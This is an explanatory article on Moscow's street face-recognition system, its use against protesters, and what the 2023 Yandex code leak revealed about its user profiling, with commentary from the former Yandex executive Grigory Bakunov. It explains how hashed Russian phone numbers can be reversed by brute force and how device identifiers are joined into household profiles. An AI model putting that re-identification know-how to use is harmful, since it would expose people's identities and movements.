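# Grigory Bakunov on face recognition, surveillance and privacy

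## Who Bakunov is and how Moscow's face recognition works

Grigory Bakunov is a Russian engineer and a former executive of Yandex, the company behind Russia's best-known search engine. He comments on technology for a Russian-speaking audience, and has discussed Moscow's street cameras and the data that companies like Yandex hold on their users. Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify the person. Faces and voices are kinds of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. Moscow began testing the software on its street cameras in 2017, and that year Bakunov wrote on the messaging app Telegram about how hard those cameras are to avoid.

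### Career and channels

East-West Digital News' *Top Yandex engineer develops anti-facial recognition techology* calls Bakunov Yandex's director of technology distribution. ForkLog's *Yandex Technology Distribution Executive Praises the Blockchain Technology*, a report on a conference talk he gave one 23 December, apparently in the mid-2010s, gives him a similar job title. Bakunov admitted in a lecture at ITMO University in St Petersburg that this "may sound strange", and ITMO News' *I do my best* reports his explanation. Every few years he took a new piece of research, turned it into a product with a business around it, ran it with a team for a couple of years, then left it and started on the next one. His latest products at that point were the voice assistant Alisa and Yandex.Health.

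Bakunov launched products, but neither of the two he named involves cameras. He speaks about Yandex as an insider, but about Moscow's surveillance network as an outside engineer.

Press accounts also list deputy CTO and senior systems administrator among his past posts, without dates. He probably held both before the distribution job, because that is his title in all three reports from his time at the company. He left in 2019. He must have given the ITMO lecture around then, because in it he mentions that Amazon became the top seller of batteries in the United States in 2019. Later coverage is less specific about his rank. A report on the 2023 leak of Yandex source code, reposted by the security firm Vumetric, calls him only a former senior executive.

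He now speaks mostly through his own channels. He writes the Telegram channel Addmeto and goes by bobuk online. Apple Podcasts credits the Russian-language technology podcast Radio-T to five people, all under nicknames, including Bobuk. An account named bobuk on the code-sharing site GitHub hosts a proposed specification for Yandex.Islands, a Yandex search project, which fits what is known of his career. Neither page gives a real name, so the link to Bakunov rests on the nickname.

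His public record consists of posts, talks and comments to journalists. It includes no research paper on face recognition and no political programme, and most of his talks were about other subjects. At ITMO he said that internet users are getting older and that this will change web design, shopping and health technology. In the talk that ForkLog covered, he made fun of the phrase "internet of things" by counting the things in his own flat. If every mug and shirt reported its condition, he said, his flat would have up to ten thousand devices and a block of a thousand flats would have ten million, and nobody had worked out how to connect them. This use of a household example and quick arithmetic is fairly typical of how he argues. He doesn't avoid gadgets that collect personal data, and told the ITMO students that he owned three devices that track sleep.

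### From a face to an alert

Unlocking a phone with a face is easier than recognizing people on the street, because the phone only checks whether one face matches one stored face. Street cameras film strangers, and the software has to compare each of them with a watchlist, a set of stored faces such as those of wanted people.

Moscow's system has two main parts, according to ICT.Moscow's *Face Recognition in the City Video Surveillance System*, a 2023 description on a site that the city government supports. A detector marks the faces in video frames, and a set of algorithms turns each marked face into what ICT.Moscow calls a unique digital code. This is more commonly called a face template, a list of numbers that the software computes from a face and compares with other such lists.

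In *The end of privacy*, a 2016 investigation for the news site Meduza, the journalist Daniil Turovsky explains how software learns to compute these numbers. He interviewed Artem Kukharenko, the founder of NTechLab, the Moscow company whose software the city tested first. Its algorithm, FaceN, is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. The programmers gave it millions of photographs labelled by person. From these the network learned which features tell people apart and how much weight to give each. It described each face with about 80 numbers. The features might include eye size, eyebrow thickness or lip shape, but even NTechLab's specialists did not know what many of the numbers stood for.

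After that the comparison is arithmetic. Kukharenko would not go into the details of his network, which he treated as a trade secret, but a common method in the field treats each template as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and measures the angle between two arrows. For a passer-by's template *x* and a stored template *y*, the likeness score is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

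The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The software calculates the score for every face on the watchlist and raises an alert if the highest one passes a threshold the operators chose in advance.

In Moscow, the police supply the photographs for the watchlist and receive the alerts. Kukharenko described a warning sent to an officer near the camera. The whole process takes seconds, according to the city's launch announcement, mos.ru's *Moscow has one of the world's largest CCTV systems with face recognition*. NTechLab provides the algorithm, and the city provides the video. Mikhail Ivanov, the company's later chief executive, said of the video streams and databases that "none of these streams or databases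 belong to us", in an interview for The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* (2019).

This division helps make sense of ICT.Moscow's claim that the software does not identify citizens and only determines how closely one image matches another. That is correct for the comparison itself, which produces only a score. The name comes from the police record linked to the stored face, and an officer who receives the alert can immediately connect the match to that name.

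A low threshold produces more false matches, which are alerts that name the wrong person, while a high one makes the system miss more people on the watchlist, who may be wearing a hat or looking down at a phone. A longer watchlist also produces more false matches. As an invented example, if the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons and the watchlist holds 10,000 faces, about one in every hundred passers-by who are not on the list sets off an alert, because the software compares each of them with all 10,000 faces. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that makes roughly 1,000 false matches daily.

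A single accuracy figure is of little use for the same reason. An NTechLab representative told The Bell that the company's service identified people from photographs with 95% accuracy, but without knowing the database size and the threshold, we can't tell how well it would work with a street camera. Performance also depends on the task, as the contest that made NTechLab's name showed. The University of Washington ran it in 2015. In one test, with 100,000 photographs of people of the same age group, NTechLab's FaceN found 73.3% of the faces it had to find, against 70.5% for Google's system. In another test, FaceN scored only 52%, against 74.5% for Google's.

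How well a network recognizes faces also depends on the pictures it was trained on. Anton Konushin, the Moscow State University researcher who had taught Kukharenko, told Turovsky that a network trained on photographs from the social network VKontakte will not do very well on footage from street cameras, although its makers can retrain it. People choose flattering, well-lit pictures for their profiles, while a camera above a doorway records whoever walks past. All these figures are about a decade old and the software has changed since, but Konushin's point about training data still applies.

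Moscow has since stopped relying on one supplier. By 2023 it ran algorithms from four vendors behind a single detector, which ICT.Moscow explains as a way to combine their strengths and improve accuracy. ICT.Moscow does not explain how the four results are combined into one decision. Requiring all four to agree before an alert goes out would reduce false matches but miss more wanted people, while requiring only one match would do the opposite. A practical drawback of using several vendors is that each algorithm needs its own version of the watchlist, because templates from one vendor's software are normally useless to another's.

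A watchlist can also come from social media. NTechLab's algorithm also powered FindFace, an app that became publicly available in February 2016. A user photographed a stranger, and the app compared the face with templates made from VKontakte profile pictures and returned the matching profile. In June 2018, the company announced that it was closing the service to private users so it could concentrate on government and corporate clients.

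### Searching the past

The live check compares people with the watchlist as they walk by. Retrospective search uses the same mathematics to trace one person's past movements through stored camera footage. An investigator starts with one face, and the software compares it with all the faces in the recordings to produce a series of places and times. When it announced the launch, the city said the system would find the same face in recordings from several cameras and so help the police reconstruct a suspect's route.

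The two affect ordinary residents differently. In the live check, someone who is not on the watchlist should pass without an alert, unless there is a false match. A retrospective search can look for anyone who walked past a camera, as long as the footage is still in storage, including people the police had no interest in that day. Turovsky wrote that the security services would be able to run the software on old footage of the 6 May 2012 rally on Bolotnaya Square and look for new suspects, four years after the event.

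The system requires central storage, so footage from across the city goes to a data centre overseen by the city's IT department. At launch, about 16,000 users had access, including the police and the federal and regional security agencies. The city said that each agency had its own level of access, that the police had to ask for specific information, and that the system recorded every request.

The launch announcement mentions that the software can also tell a person's gender and age. This is a separate task from recognition. The software sorts a face into a group, which requires no watchlist and does not identify the person.

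### The Moscow network since 2016

Moscow had surveillance cameras long before it had face recognition software. The city's first surveillance centre, in the Basmanny district, was running by April 2007. In 2013 the city tested a television channel where the public could watch feeds from some halls and public spaces in the Konkovo district.

Face recognition began with NTechLab, which signed an agreement with the city government in May 2016 to test its software on the footage. The mayor's office ran the first trial in 2017. According to the IT department, the trial mostly used street cameras "to provide security during mass protests", beginning with the protests that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny led on 12 June. The public announcement on mos.ru is undated but mentions camera installations due by June 2018, so it probably dates from the second half of 2017. At the 2018 football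 World Cup, police officers carried smartphones that alerted them when a camera recognised a face from a wanted notice.

By 2019 the system had cost $120 million, according to The Bell, and City Hall was promising to take recognition beyond the trials.

The trials had begun at protests, and around 2019 the city's IT department placed an order worth 260 million rubles, about $4 million, for surveillance of protests and other mass gatherings. The Moscow Times' *Moscow to Deploy Facial-Recognition Tech at Rallies* reported this from the business daily Vedomosti, which had found the order in public procurement documents. The article gives no year, but it converts the sum at about 65 rubles to the dollar, which was the rate in 2019 and early 2020. The contractor, Sitronics, was a technology firm that belonged to the conglomerate AFK Sistema. It was to put cameras along protest routes and stream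 live video to security officials. The order also covered face recognition, but Alexander Gorbatko, the deputy head of the IT department, said that this would start once the surveillance system was permanently in place.

The system was extended more widely around 2020. ICT.Moscow has police results from it for all of 2021, so it was in regular use soon after the extension.

How many cameras can recognise a face is harder to pin down than it should be, because the published figures count different things.

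| Year | Source | Cameras | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Turovsky | over 100,000 | all city cameras, before recognition |
| 2017 | The Bell | 1,500 | cameras in the recognition trial |
| 2017 (probably) | mos.ru | 160,000 | the whole network, but also the number "connected" to recognition |
| around 2019 | The Moscow Times | 160,000 | the whole network, only some of it with recognition |
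| 2023 | ICT.Moscow | 105,000 | cameras connected to the recognition module |

The mos.ru figure does not fit with the others. If 160,000 cameras had recognition in 2017, the number would have fallen by a third by 2023, even though the city was extending the system in those years. It is much more likely that the announcement gave the size of the whole network as the number with recognition, or that "connected" meant only that the software could in principle use any of those cameras. In either case, if the total stayed at about 160,000, around two thirds of the network had recognition in 2023.

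There is no firm count of cameras for 2026. The most recent dated figure is 105,000 cameras with face recognition, given by ICT.Moscow in April 2023. At the time of the Sitronics order, the city planned to reach 200,000 cameras within the year, but that was a target, and The Bell recalls that one of Moscow's earlier surveillance systems turned out to contain fake cameras.

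## Bakunov's view of city cameras and the case for them

Bakunov's only traceable statement about Moscow's cameras is a short Telegram post from August 2017, a month before the city announced its face recognition system. ict.az's *The colleague of "Yandex" came up with a makeup deceiving the algorithms* (2017) reported the news on 22 August. East-West Digital News quotes the post in an English translation from Russia Beyond The Headlines, so the wording is the translator's.

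### The 2017 post

Bakunov wrote that different people use face recognition for different purposes and that "it's impossible to move around Moscow avoiding cameras". The first point was plainly true in 2017, when anyone with a phone could still look up a stranger through FindFace while the city ran its own trial. Limits on the police alone would therefore not have covered every use of the technology.

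The second was truer of cameras than of recognition. That September the city connected just over 3,000 cameras to the software, according to *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info. That was about 2% of the network. Muscovites could hardly avoid being filmed, but most cameras could not yet be used to identify them as they walked past. Searching stored footage later narrows the gap between being filmed and being identified.

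Bakunov worked on makeup that would hide a face from recognition software, but he dropped the project because people could use it to deceive banks and the police.

If nobody can avoid the cameras, and a tool for hiding from them is too dangerous to offer, then only the law or the operator's own restraint can protect a passer-by. Bakunov did not draw this conclusion in the quoted passages, but it mostly follows from them. He was judging a product for general sale, though, which leaves open whether one person may cover their face. Covering it may not work for long anyway. Anton Maltsev, a developer of recognition software, told OVD-Info that shops' systems stopped working when people began wearing medical masks, but that retraining fixed this within a month or two.

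He also considered the misuse of hiding tools, which can help fraudsters, but not of camera networks, which can help stalkers. The same worry applies to both, though it is unknown whether Bakunov would agree. Searches of the Russian-language web found no later comment from him on city cameras, whether about rules, bans or protesters. The searches did not cover his Telegram channel's archive or his podcast episodes, where such a comment would most likely be.

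On 15 October 2021 the Moscow metro began letting passengers at more than 240 stations pay by looking at a camera on the turnstile, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Metro Introduces ‘World’s First’ Pay-by-Face System* (2021). The searches found no comment from Bakunov on this either, so we can't tell from them whether he approves.

### The city's case

Face recognition software can check a rush-hour crowd against thousands of wanted faces, which no police officer can do. A wanted man who stays away from his home address still has to travel, and in Moscow that often means taking the metro. Early results supported the case for the cameras. At the 2018 World Cup, about 500 cameras helped police detain around 180 people in several cities, according to the head of the state corporation Rostec, cited by OVD-Info. In July 2021 the metro's system detected 221 people on a list of wanted suspects,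 according to the authorities' count cited in Human Rights Watch's *Russia*.

The mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, gave a much larger number on 5 August 2026, in an interview covered in Вести.Ру's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. He said that over the past year a system called Sphere had helped police detain more than 30,000 people on the federal wanted list. Sphere covers major transport sites in 60 Russian regions, so the figure is not specific to Moscow. Sobyanin argued that the regions have to work together because criminals move between them. He also said car theft had become "exotic" because thieves now know that the police will find them.

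On 26 November 2026 Sobyanin showed the Moscow system to Vladimir Putin at an AI conference and said it had cut crime, including theft, robbery and car theft, by "tens of times". Putin replied only that it really helps a lot, according to РИА Новости's *Путин* (2026).

Many residents seem to agree too. In August 2020 the independent pollster Levada found that about half of Muscovites approved of the technology and said it helped fight crime, as Bacchi reported that November for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Even Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, which was suing the city, told Bacchi that the technology could have helpful uses, though he wanted rules and guarantees.

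The 30,000 detentions should be assessed separately from the fall in crime. Police can trace a detention back to an alert, so an accurate count is decent evidence that the system finds wanted people, but it doesn't show how many of them the police would have caught anyway.

The crime figures are weaker evidence. Sobyanin gave no starting year for the fall, and Moscow's system became fully operational only in 2020, so it can't explain much of any drop before then. Car theft has also fallen sharply in countries without such a network, partly because carmakers began fitting electronic immobilisers. A fairer test would compare districts that received recognition early with similar districts that got it later. Suppose burglaries fell from 100 to 60 in the first group and from 100 to 70 in the second. The cameras could then account for only about 10 of the 40 fewer burglaries in the first group.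 Neither Sobyanin nor Putin offered such a comparison. In August, when he was heading the ruling party's election list, Sobyanin himself gave the police most of the credit.

A 2026 trial at London railway stations shows how easy it is to confuse the two causes. Crime fell while the British Transport Police had face recognition cameras in place, although by August the cameras had not produced one confirmed match. According to Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, the force attributed the fall to broader policing and the extra officers. The cameras may still have deterred some people, but nobody could tell that from the crime figures.

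### Use against protesters

The software works the same way whether a stored face belongs to a murderer or to someone who once protested. The dispute about purpose is therefore mostly about who goes on the watchlist and whom the police look for in old footage.

In October 2017, The Interpreter's *New Russian Facial-Recognition Tech May Fight Crime* (2017) reported that the authorities were using FindFace technology both to catch wanted criminals and to deter opposition supporters from demonstrating. *Russia Is Building One of the World's Largest Facial Recognition Networks* (Light, 2019) reports that in August 2018 a policeman stopped Mikhail Aksel, a 21-year-old opposition activist, at a Moscow metro station and told him that the security system had identified him as a wanted criminal.

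OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports at least 595 cases known by August 2023 in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters. In 141 of them, police made "preventive" detentions of people who might protest, often on public holidays, whether or not anyone had planned a protest. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) counted at least 43 arrests through face recognition in the metro on one holiday, 12 June 2022.

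Court papers published by OVD-Info describe such a detention. At about 19:44 on 30 September 2022, a Sphere operator told a police officer that someone resembling a listed man was walking through a metro station. Police detained the man, who had been on the list for nine days, on the platform at 19:46. In another case, an operator texted police that a woman listed for taking part in a rally had entered a station, and officers took her off the train. Sobyanin credits the same system with the 30,000 detentions of people on the federal wanted list. It is unclear whether any of them were protesters.

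Retrospective search came into wide use in Moscow in 2021. On 21 April the police let a rally for Alexei Navalny go ahead with few arrests, then began going to people's homes over the following days. They took a student, Artem Pugachev, from his dormitory, and a court gave him ten days in jail. In court he watched the evidence, a recording from an ordinary city camera that showed people streaming past and froze as he turned his face towards the camera. OVD-Info recorded at least 454 detentions after protests in 2021, 363 of them over this rally. By the official count about 6,000 people attended, so the police later detained roughly one in sixteen.

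Some of those detentions may not have involved face recognition. OVD-Info infers its use partly from the large number of unknown people the police managed to identify, and found explicit mentions in only six first-instance rulings from 2021. Stronger evidence comes from some case files that give a percentage of likeness between two pictures, such as 77.87% for an activist wearing a medical mask. Officers also showed Sergei Obukhov, a Communist member of parliament, a phone screen comparing a video of him with an old photograph. Because OVD-Info depends largely on people who contact it, its totals are a minimum and can't show how common the practice is.

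The chief executive of NTechLab, the company behind the first algorithm, told The Bell in 2019 that the government had not asked it to analyse data on people at opposition protests. This could well be true, because the police can do that without the supplier. Toloka, a subsidiary of Bakunov's former employer Yandex, helped train the software that Russia uses, according to an investigation by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarised. According to the same summary, the authorities identified at least 19 demonstrators from camera images after Navalny's death in 2024.

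The most important legal test began with a one-man protest in 2019, when Nikolai Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of the political prisoner Konstantin Kotov. A police anti-extremism unit found a video of this on Telegram, used camera footage to trace his movements, and had him arrested in the metro. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on 4 July 2023. *Glukhin proti Rusku* (2024), a summary by the Czech Supreme Court (Nejvyšší soud), lists the case under Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention, which protect private life and free expression.

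No document in the case stated outright that the police had used face recognition, but the court treated it as proven, based on Glukhin's account, the police's vague description of their search and OVD-Info's research. It held that Russia had no legal framework restricting the technology and that using it on a peaceful protester was excessive. The court therefore didn't condemn face recognition as such, and a city with clear rules and a watchlist of violent offenders would have a stronger defence.

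Russian courts, by contrast, have sided with the city. In October 2019 the activist Alyona Popova sued the city for processing biometric data without written consent, as Human Rights Watch's *Russian Activist Fights Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) describes. In March 2020 a Moscow court dismissed a complaint against the system and ruled that it did not violate citizens' privacy. Moscow courts have accepted the city's defence that its footage is not personal data because the police, not the city, identify people. That defence leaves the sensitive step to the police, who don't disclose how they handle the results, so the public can't examine it. By the end of 2022 detainees had also filed 18 suits, with OVD-Info's help, over preventive detentions, and first-instance courts had rejected every known challenge. Russia refuses to carry out the European Court's rulings.

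The law, in other words, has so far given Muscovites little protection. That leaves the restraint of the people who run the system.

### The trade in camera searches

In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a 20-year-old volunteer for Roskomsvoboda, answered a Telegram advertisement offering searches of Moscow's cameras. She paid 16,000 roubles, about $200, and sent a photograph of herself. Nobody asked what the search was for. Two days later the seller sent her 79 snapshots from the previous month, with times and addresses. It was easy to work out her home, workplace and daily habits from them, and her lawyer pointed out that a burglar or an abusive former partner could have bought the same list.

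The city's IT department told Bacchi that reports of illegal access were rare and that it referred them for investigation. After the case became public, the authorities placed two police officers under investigation. The Verge covered the case in *Moscow’s facial recognition system can be hijacked for just $200, report shows* (2020), but the case did not require hacking. If the suspicion against the officers was right, people with legitimate access had sold what they could see.

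This is hard to prevent in a system with so many users. If one in a thousand of the 16,000 users at launch were willing to sell, there would be 16 sellers. The request log helps investigators find a culprit afterwards, but a corrupt search can look much like an honest one. *Campaign against facial recognition*, a Russian appeal for a ban until the technology is transparent and safe, alleges that people with access also spy on relatives and friends.

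Shorter storage would limit the damage, because a seller can't search deleted data. Kuznetsova's lawyers noted in court that Moscow's policy limited storage to two to five days, but she received a month of her movements. Either the system kept the footage past the limit, or it kept a record of faces and places after the footage was deleted.

### False matches

Human Rights Watch described two cases of harm from false matches in Moscow in late 2020. Police detained Sergey Mezhuyev in the metro, then searched and fingerprinted him. They admitted the mistake but warned that his troubles would continue until they found the right man. He said the system had compared his face with a rough composite sketch. Anton Leushin was interrogated for six hours after a security officer at a shopping mall mistook him for a thief, and was released once he proved his alibi.

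The London railway trial gives a better idea of how often this happens than individual cases do, because the police counted both faces and alerts. The pilot began on 11 February 2026. Cameras on station concourses compared passengers' faces with a watchlist, and an officer checked each alert before deciding whether to approach anyone, according to the British Transport Police website. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000 and got one alert, which was wrong.

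The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) called this a "100% fail rate", which is correct as a share of alerts. The trial's real weakness was that it caught nobody. Its rate of false matches was very low, at one in half a million faces, and the force said it had deliberately set a high threshold to keep that rate low.

Police in Western Australia had a better result in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, gives nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans, which the police calculate as an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the method. Dividing by alerts instead of scans would give a much higher rate. The police reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people found for welfare checks. If these don't overlap, about 3% of alerts were wrong.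 Statewatch has arrest figures for two other British deployments.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122 | 8.8 | Bot Mutiny |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 5.3 | Statewatch |
| London, first four months of 2026 | 1.7 million | 44 | 2.6 | Statewatch |
| London rail trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 | Liang |

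These differences don't show which software is better. Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, is quoted in Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026) as saying that results depend on the place, the time of day, the watchlist and how likely the people on it are to turn up.

An invented example shows how much that last factor matters. Suppose cameras record 10 million face passes, and wanted people account for 200 of them. The software catches 80% of those 200, and it produces one false match per 100,000 passes by everyone else. With *N* passes in all, *w* of them by wanted people, a detection rate *d* and a false match rate *f*, the share of alerts that are correct is

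*wd* / (*wd* + (*N* − *w*)*f*)

The software raises 160 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so roughly 62% of alerts are correct, and it misses 40 passes by wanted people. If wanted people made only 20 passes, the software would, with the same accuracy, raise 16 correct alerts and still about 100 wrong ones, so only 14% would be correct. Most alerts can therefore be wrong even when the error rate per face is low, because nearly everyone who walks past is not wanted.

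The 30,000 detentions Sobyanin cited correspond to the 160 correct alerts in this example, assuming the police detained the right people. He gave no number for wrong alerts, which is needed to work out what share of Sphere's alerts are wrong.

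## Bakunov on what Yandex knows and who can use it

In late January 2023, several years after Bakunov left Yandex, another former employee leaked almost 45 gigabytes of the company's source code, which appeared on a hacking forum. Anyone who can read source code, the text that programmers write, can work out what a program does with the data it receives.

### The leak

Bakunov told the news site BleepingComputer that the motive for the Yandex source code leak was political and that the former employee had not tried to sell the code to competitors. He added that the leak contained no customer data. His comments appear in Vumetric's *Yandex denies hack, blames source code leak on former employee* (2023).

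The age of the files only partly supports a political motive. The software engineer Arseniy Shestakov, who checked the leak with current and former Yandex staff, thought the code dated from about February 2022. If so, the privacy engineer McCrea (2023) points out in *The Yandex Leak*, someone copied it around the day Russia invaded Ukraine and kept it for 11 months. But she also found test results from July 2022 among the files, so at least part of the copying happened months into the war. The release of the code online for anyone to download probably supports Bakunov's account better than either date does.

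In a statement on 31 January, Yandex (2023) called the leaked code outdated and said it had never used some parts of it. *What the Yandex Source Code Leak Reveals About Security Risks*, a secondhand summary by BestHub, reports that Bakunov thought the code might be 90% identical to the live version. Both can be true, because code a few months old is outdated but mostly unchanged. However, Bakunov was estimating from memory, since he had left Yandex years earlier. Reiter (2022), in *Toxic assets*, an investigation for Meduza, dates his departure to 2018, and other reports say 2019.

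McCrea confirms that the leak held no user data. An earlier leak, in 2022, exposed the email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and orders of customers of the delivery service Yandex Food. Yandex blamed an employee for that leak too. The customers included serving agents of Russia's security services, some of whom had used official email addresses to order food to their workplaces, according to Bellingcat's *Food Delivery Leak Unmasks Russian Security Agents* (2022).

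The 2023 leak was less dangerous to individual customers, but it gave outsiders their first chance to check how Yandex processes what it collects.

### From a phone to a household

AppMetrica is analytics software that other companies build into their apps. It sends usage data to Yandex, so Yandex can have records of people who have never opened any of its services. In March 2022 the Financial Times published findings by researcher Zach Edwards that AppMetrica was sending data to servers in Russia, including data from apps aimed at Ukrainians. Yandex replied that the data was "non-personalised and very limited". It said that identifying users from the data was possible in theory but extremely hard in practice, and that it "definitely cannot do this".

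The fields McCrea found in the code are hard to reconcile with that reply. AppMetrica logs altitude, direction and speed as well as latitude and longitude. Many apps record a rough location so their makers can see where customers are, but few apart from running trackers and some games need the other three. McCrea notes that if someone used an app that logs them on a plane, its makers could see how high the plane was flying and perhaps predict where it would land. AppMetrica also logs the name of the Wi-Fi network, which at night is most people's home network.

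Crypta, the Yandex system that builds behavioural profiles for advertising, combines these fields with data from other services. In a hypothetical example, a weather app with AppMetrica reports that a phone uses the same Wi-Fi network every night, and a game on a tablet reports that network too. The phone's owner also orders taxis through a Yandex account. The taxi app links the phone to a Yandex ID, which leads to an email address and a phone number, and the shared Wi-Fi suggests that the tablet belongs to the same household. These links tie the weather app's data to an identifiable customer, even though the app never asked for a name.

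In mathematical terms this is a graph. Each identifier is a point, and a line joins any two that turn up together. All the points connected by lines, directly or through other points, count as one person or household. Connecting *n* identifiers takes only *n* − 1 lines, so 20 identifiers need 19 matches rather than one for each of the 190 possible pairs. But one wrong line merges strangers. Two people who use the same café's Wi-Fi, or whose routers have the same factory name, could end up in one household unless the system weighs other evidence. McCrea describes Crypta's matching as fuzzy, and it also uses email logins, searches and predicted home and work locations. One process plots a user's predicted home on a map and finds the neighbours' Yandex IDs.

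Users log in to all Yandex services through one system, Passport, which collects their first name, last name and phone number. Crypta matches the Passport ID to the phone number. McCrea found no code in which Crypta used the names, but a phone number is usually enough to find a person.

Crypta uses the joined data to sort people into groups, called segments, that advertisers can target. One segment covers buyers of tobacco and e-cigarettes. Another uses location data to find people who own a summer house and count their visits. A third records when someone leaves their home region and whether they go abroad. Another process appears to search email for boarding passes and hotel bookings.

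Crypta uses data from searches, AppMetrica and the taxi app to estimate how many children live in a household. It also uses voice recordings to identify children and their age range. McCrea presumes that the recordings come from Alisa, the voice assistant that Bakunov named among his own products. She accepts that an assistant that tells fairy tales needs to detect when it is talking to a child, but she objects to the result being added to an advertising profile.

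McCrea thinks that anyone with access to this data could create a segment of young men of military age who plan to leave Russia. She doesn't report finding one, but the data includes the age, sex, travel and ticket information needed to build it. The code also includes a page where staff could look up one profile by its ID and see marital status, income, children and interests. Like a retrospective search of camera footage, a search for one person is much more useful to an investigator than to an advertiser, who only needs the group.

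Another part of Crypta, called Matcher, exchanges identifiers with four large Russian telecoms companies, including the state-owned Rostelecom. Yandex sends Rostelecom a "fingerprint", a set of technical details about a device. If Rostelecom finds the same user in its own records, it sends back its ID for that person. The two companies can then refer to the same customer, which would make it easy to combine their records. But the exchange in the code covers the fingerprint and the ID, not the whole Crypta profile.

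### Why hashing does not make people anonymous

Yandex's code hashes some identifiers, meaning that it replaces each one with a fixed code computed from it. Nobody can simply run the calculation backwards. But the same input always gives the same output, so for a hashing method *h* and two identifiers *x* and *y*:

if *x* = *y*, then *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*)

A company can therefore follow a hashed phone number from one app to the next as easily as the number itself. McCrea also says that hashing probably makes an identifier more distinctive, which is wrong because a fixed calculation can't add information. Her argument still holds, since the identifiers were already unique.

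Hashing also fails when there are few possible inputs. A Russian phone number has ten digits after the country code, which allows at most ten billion numbers. An attacker can hash every one and look for the code in question. At a billion attempts a second this takes

10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

A single modern graphics card can beat that speed with MD5, one of the two hashing methods McCrea found. Russian mobile numbers begin with 9, which cuts the search to one second.

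Android device identifiers are much harder to guess. They have 64 binary digits, or about 18 billion billion possible values, so the same search would take almost 600 years. But Yandex would not have to guess, because anyone who holds the plain identifiers can hash them and see which codes they produce. McCrea found code that compares an incoming identifier with stored ones in plain form, then hashed with MD5, then hashed with SHA-1, until something matches.

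The usual fix is to mix a secret key into each identifier before hashing it. That stops outsiders from guessing the identifiers, but it doesn't stop the company, which holds the key, or a state that can make the company hand it over. Yandex could also change the key every day and delete the old one, so that nobody could link one day's data to the next. But Crypta's profiles depend on that link, so the data would lose most of its value for advertising.

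### The limits of the evidence

McCrea had code but no user records or version history. She could often tell what a part was for, but could not be sure which parts Yandex had ever run. Some of her examples, including the reply from Rostelecom, are mock-ups programmers wrote for testing.

The evidence is strongest for what data Yandex collects, because the part of AppMetrica that runs on phones is open source and anyone can check what it sends. It is harder to confirm what Crypta did with the data on Yandex's servers. But a company would be unlikely to write and test a link to Rostelecom's systems without at least planning to use it.

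Yandex issued its January statement half a year before McCrea presented her findings, and did not discuss Crypta in it. The company said it had found no evidence of harm to users' personal information, but admitted that the code broke internal rules, for example by passing taxi drivers' contacts and licence numbers from one taxi company to another. For the third time in a row, Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies, found no evidence in its 2025 rating that Yandex assesses the privacy risks of its targeted advertising.

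### Whether Yandex could refuse the state

Bakunov has suggested that Yandex was naive about how the Russian government could take over and game the tools it was building. He was talking about Yandex's news service, not its user data. This is McCrea's paraphrase, and she gives no direct source for it. The sentences around it cite MIT Technology Review, so it probably comes from the magazine's account of Yandex's decline, *How Russia killed its tech industry* (Borak, 2023).

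The judgement is plausible for the early years, when many people outside the company also hoped that firms like Yandex would modernise Russia, as The Kyiv Independent recalls. It fits the later years less well, because the warnings came early. Lev Gershenzon, the former head of the news service, recalled that in 2008 officials from the presidential administration asked Yandex to show only approved sources on its homepage and to give them access to the page's controls "in the event of war". Managers talked their way out of it, but the officials kept coming. Former employees told Reiter that in 2015 the two sides agreed on a list of 15 outlets for the top headlines, which Yandex put into effect a year later. Bakunov confirmed to her that two independent outlets, Novaya Gazeta and Ekho Moskvy, were "not allowed" there. Yandex told her that an algorithm chose the stories from registered media.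 If the former employees are right, the company's leaders understood the danger by 2015 at the latest and judged that they could not fight it.

In 2022 Bakunov himself described something closer to coercion than naivety. He told Reiter that closing the news service would have hurt the state, and that although nobody openly threatens prison, the authorities can obstruct a company until its whole business stops. Yandex had taxis, food delivery and much else to lose. The same reasoning applies to user data, although he did not say so there. A company with many businesses has collected more data than a company with a single product, and the state has more ways to put pressure on it.

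Yandex has nevertheless refused some demands. In 2019 the Federal Security Service (FSB) asked for the encryption keys to Yandex's email and cloud storage. Months later Yandex had still not handed them over, because they could have exposed passwords for all its services, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Russia had blocked Telegram for a similar refusal. Yandex avoided being blocked because the government interceded and promised support in dealing with the FSB, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company can do when the whole state wants the data.

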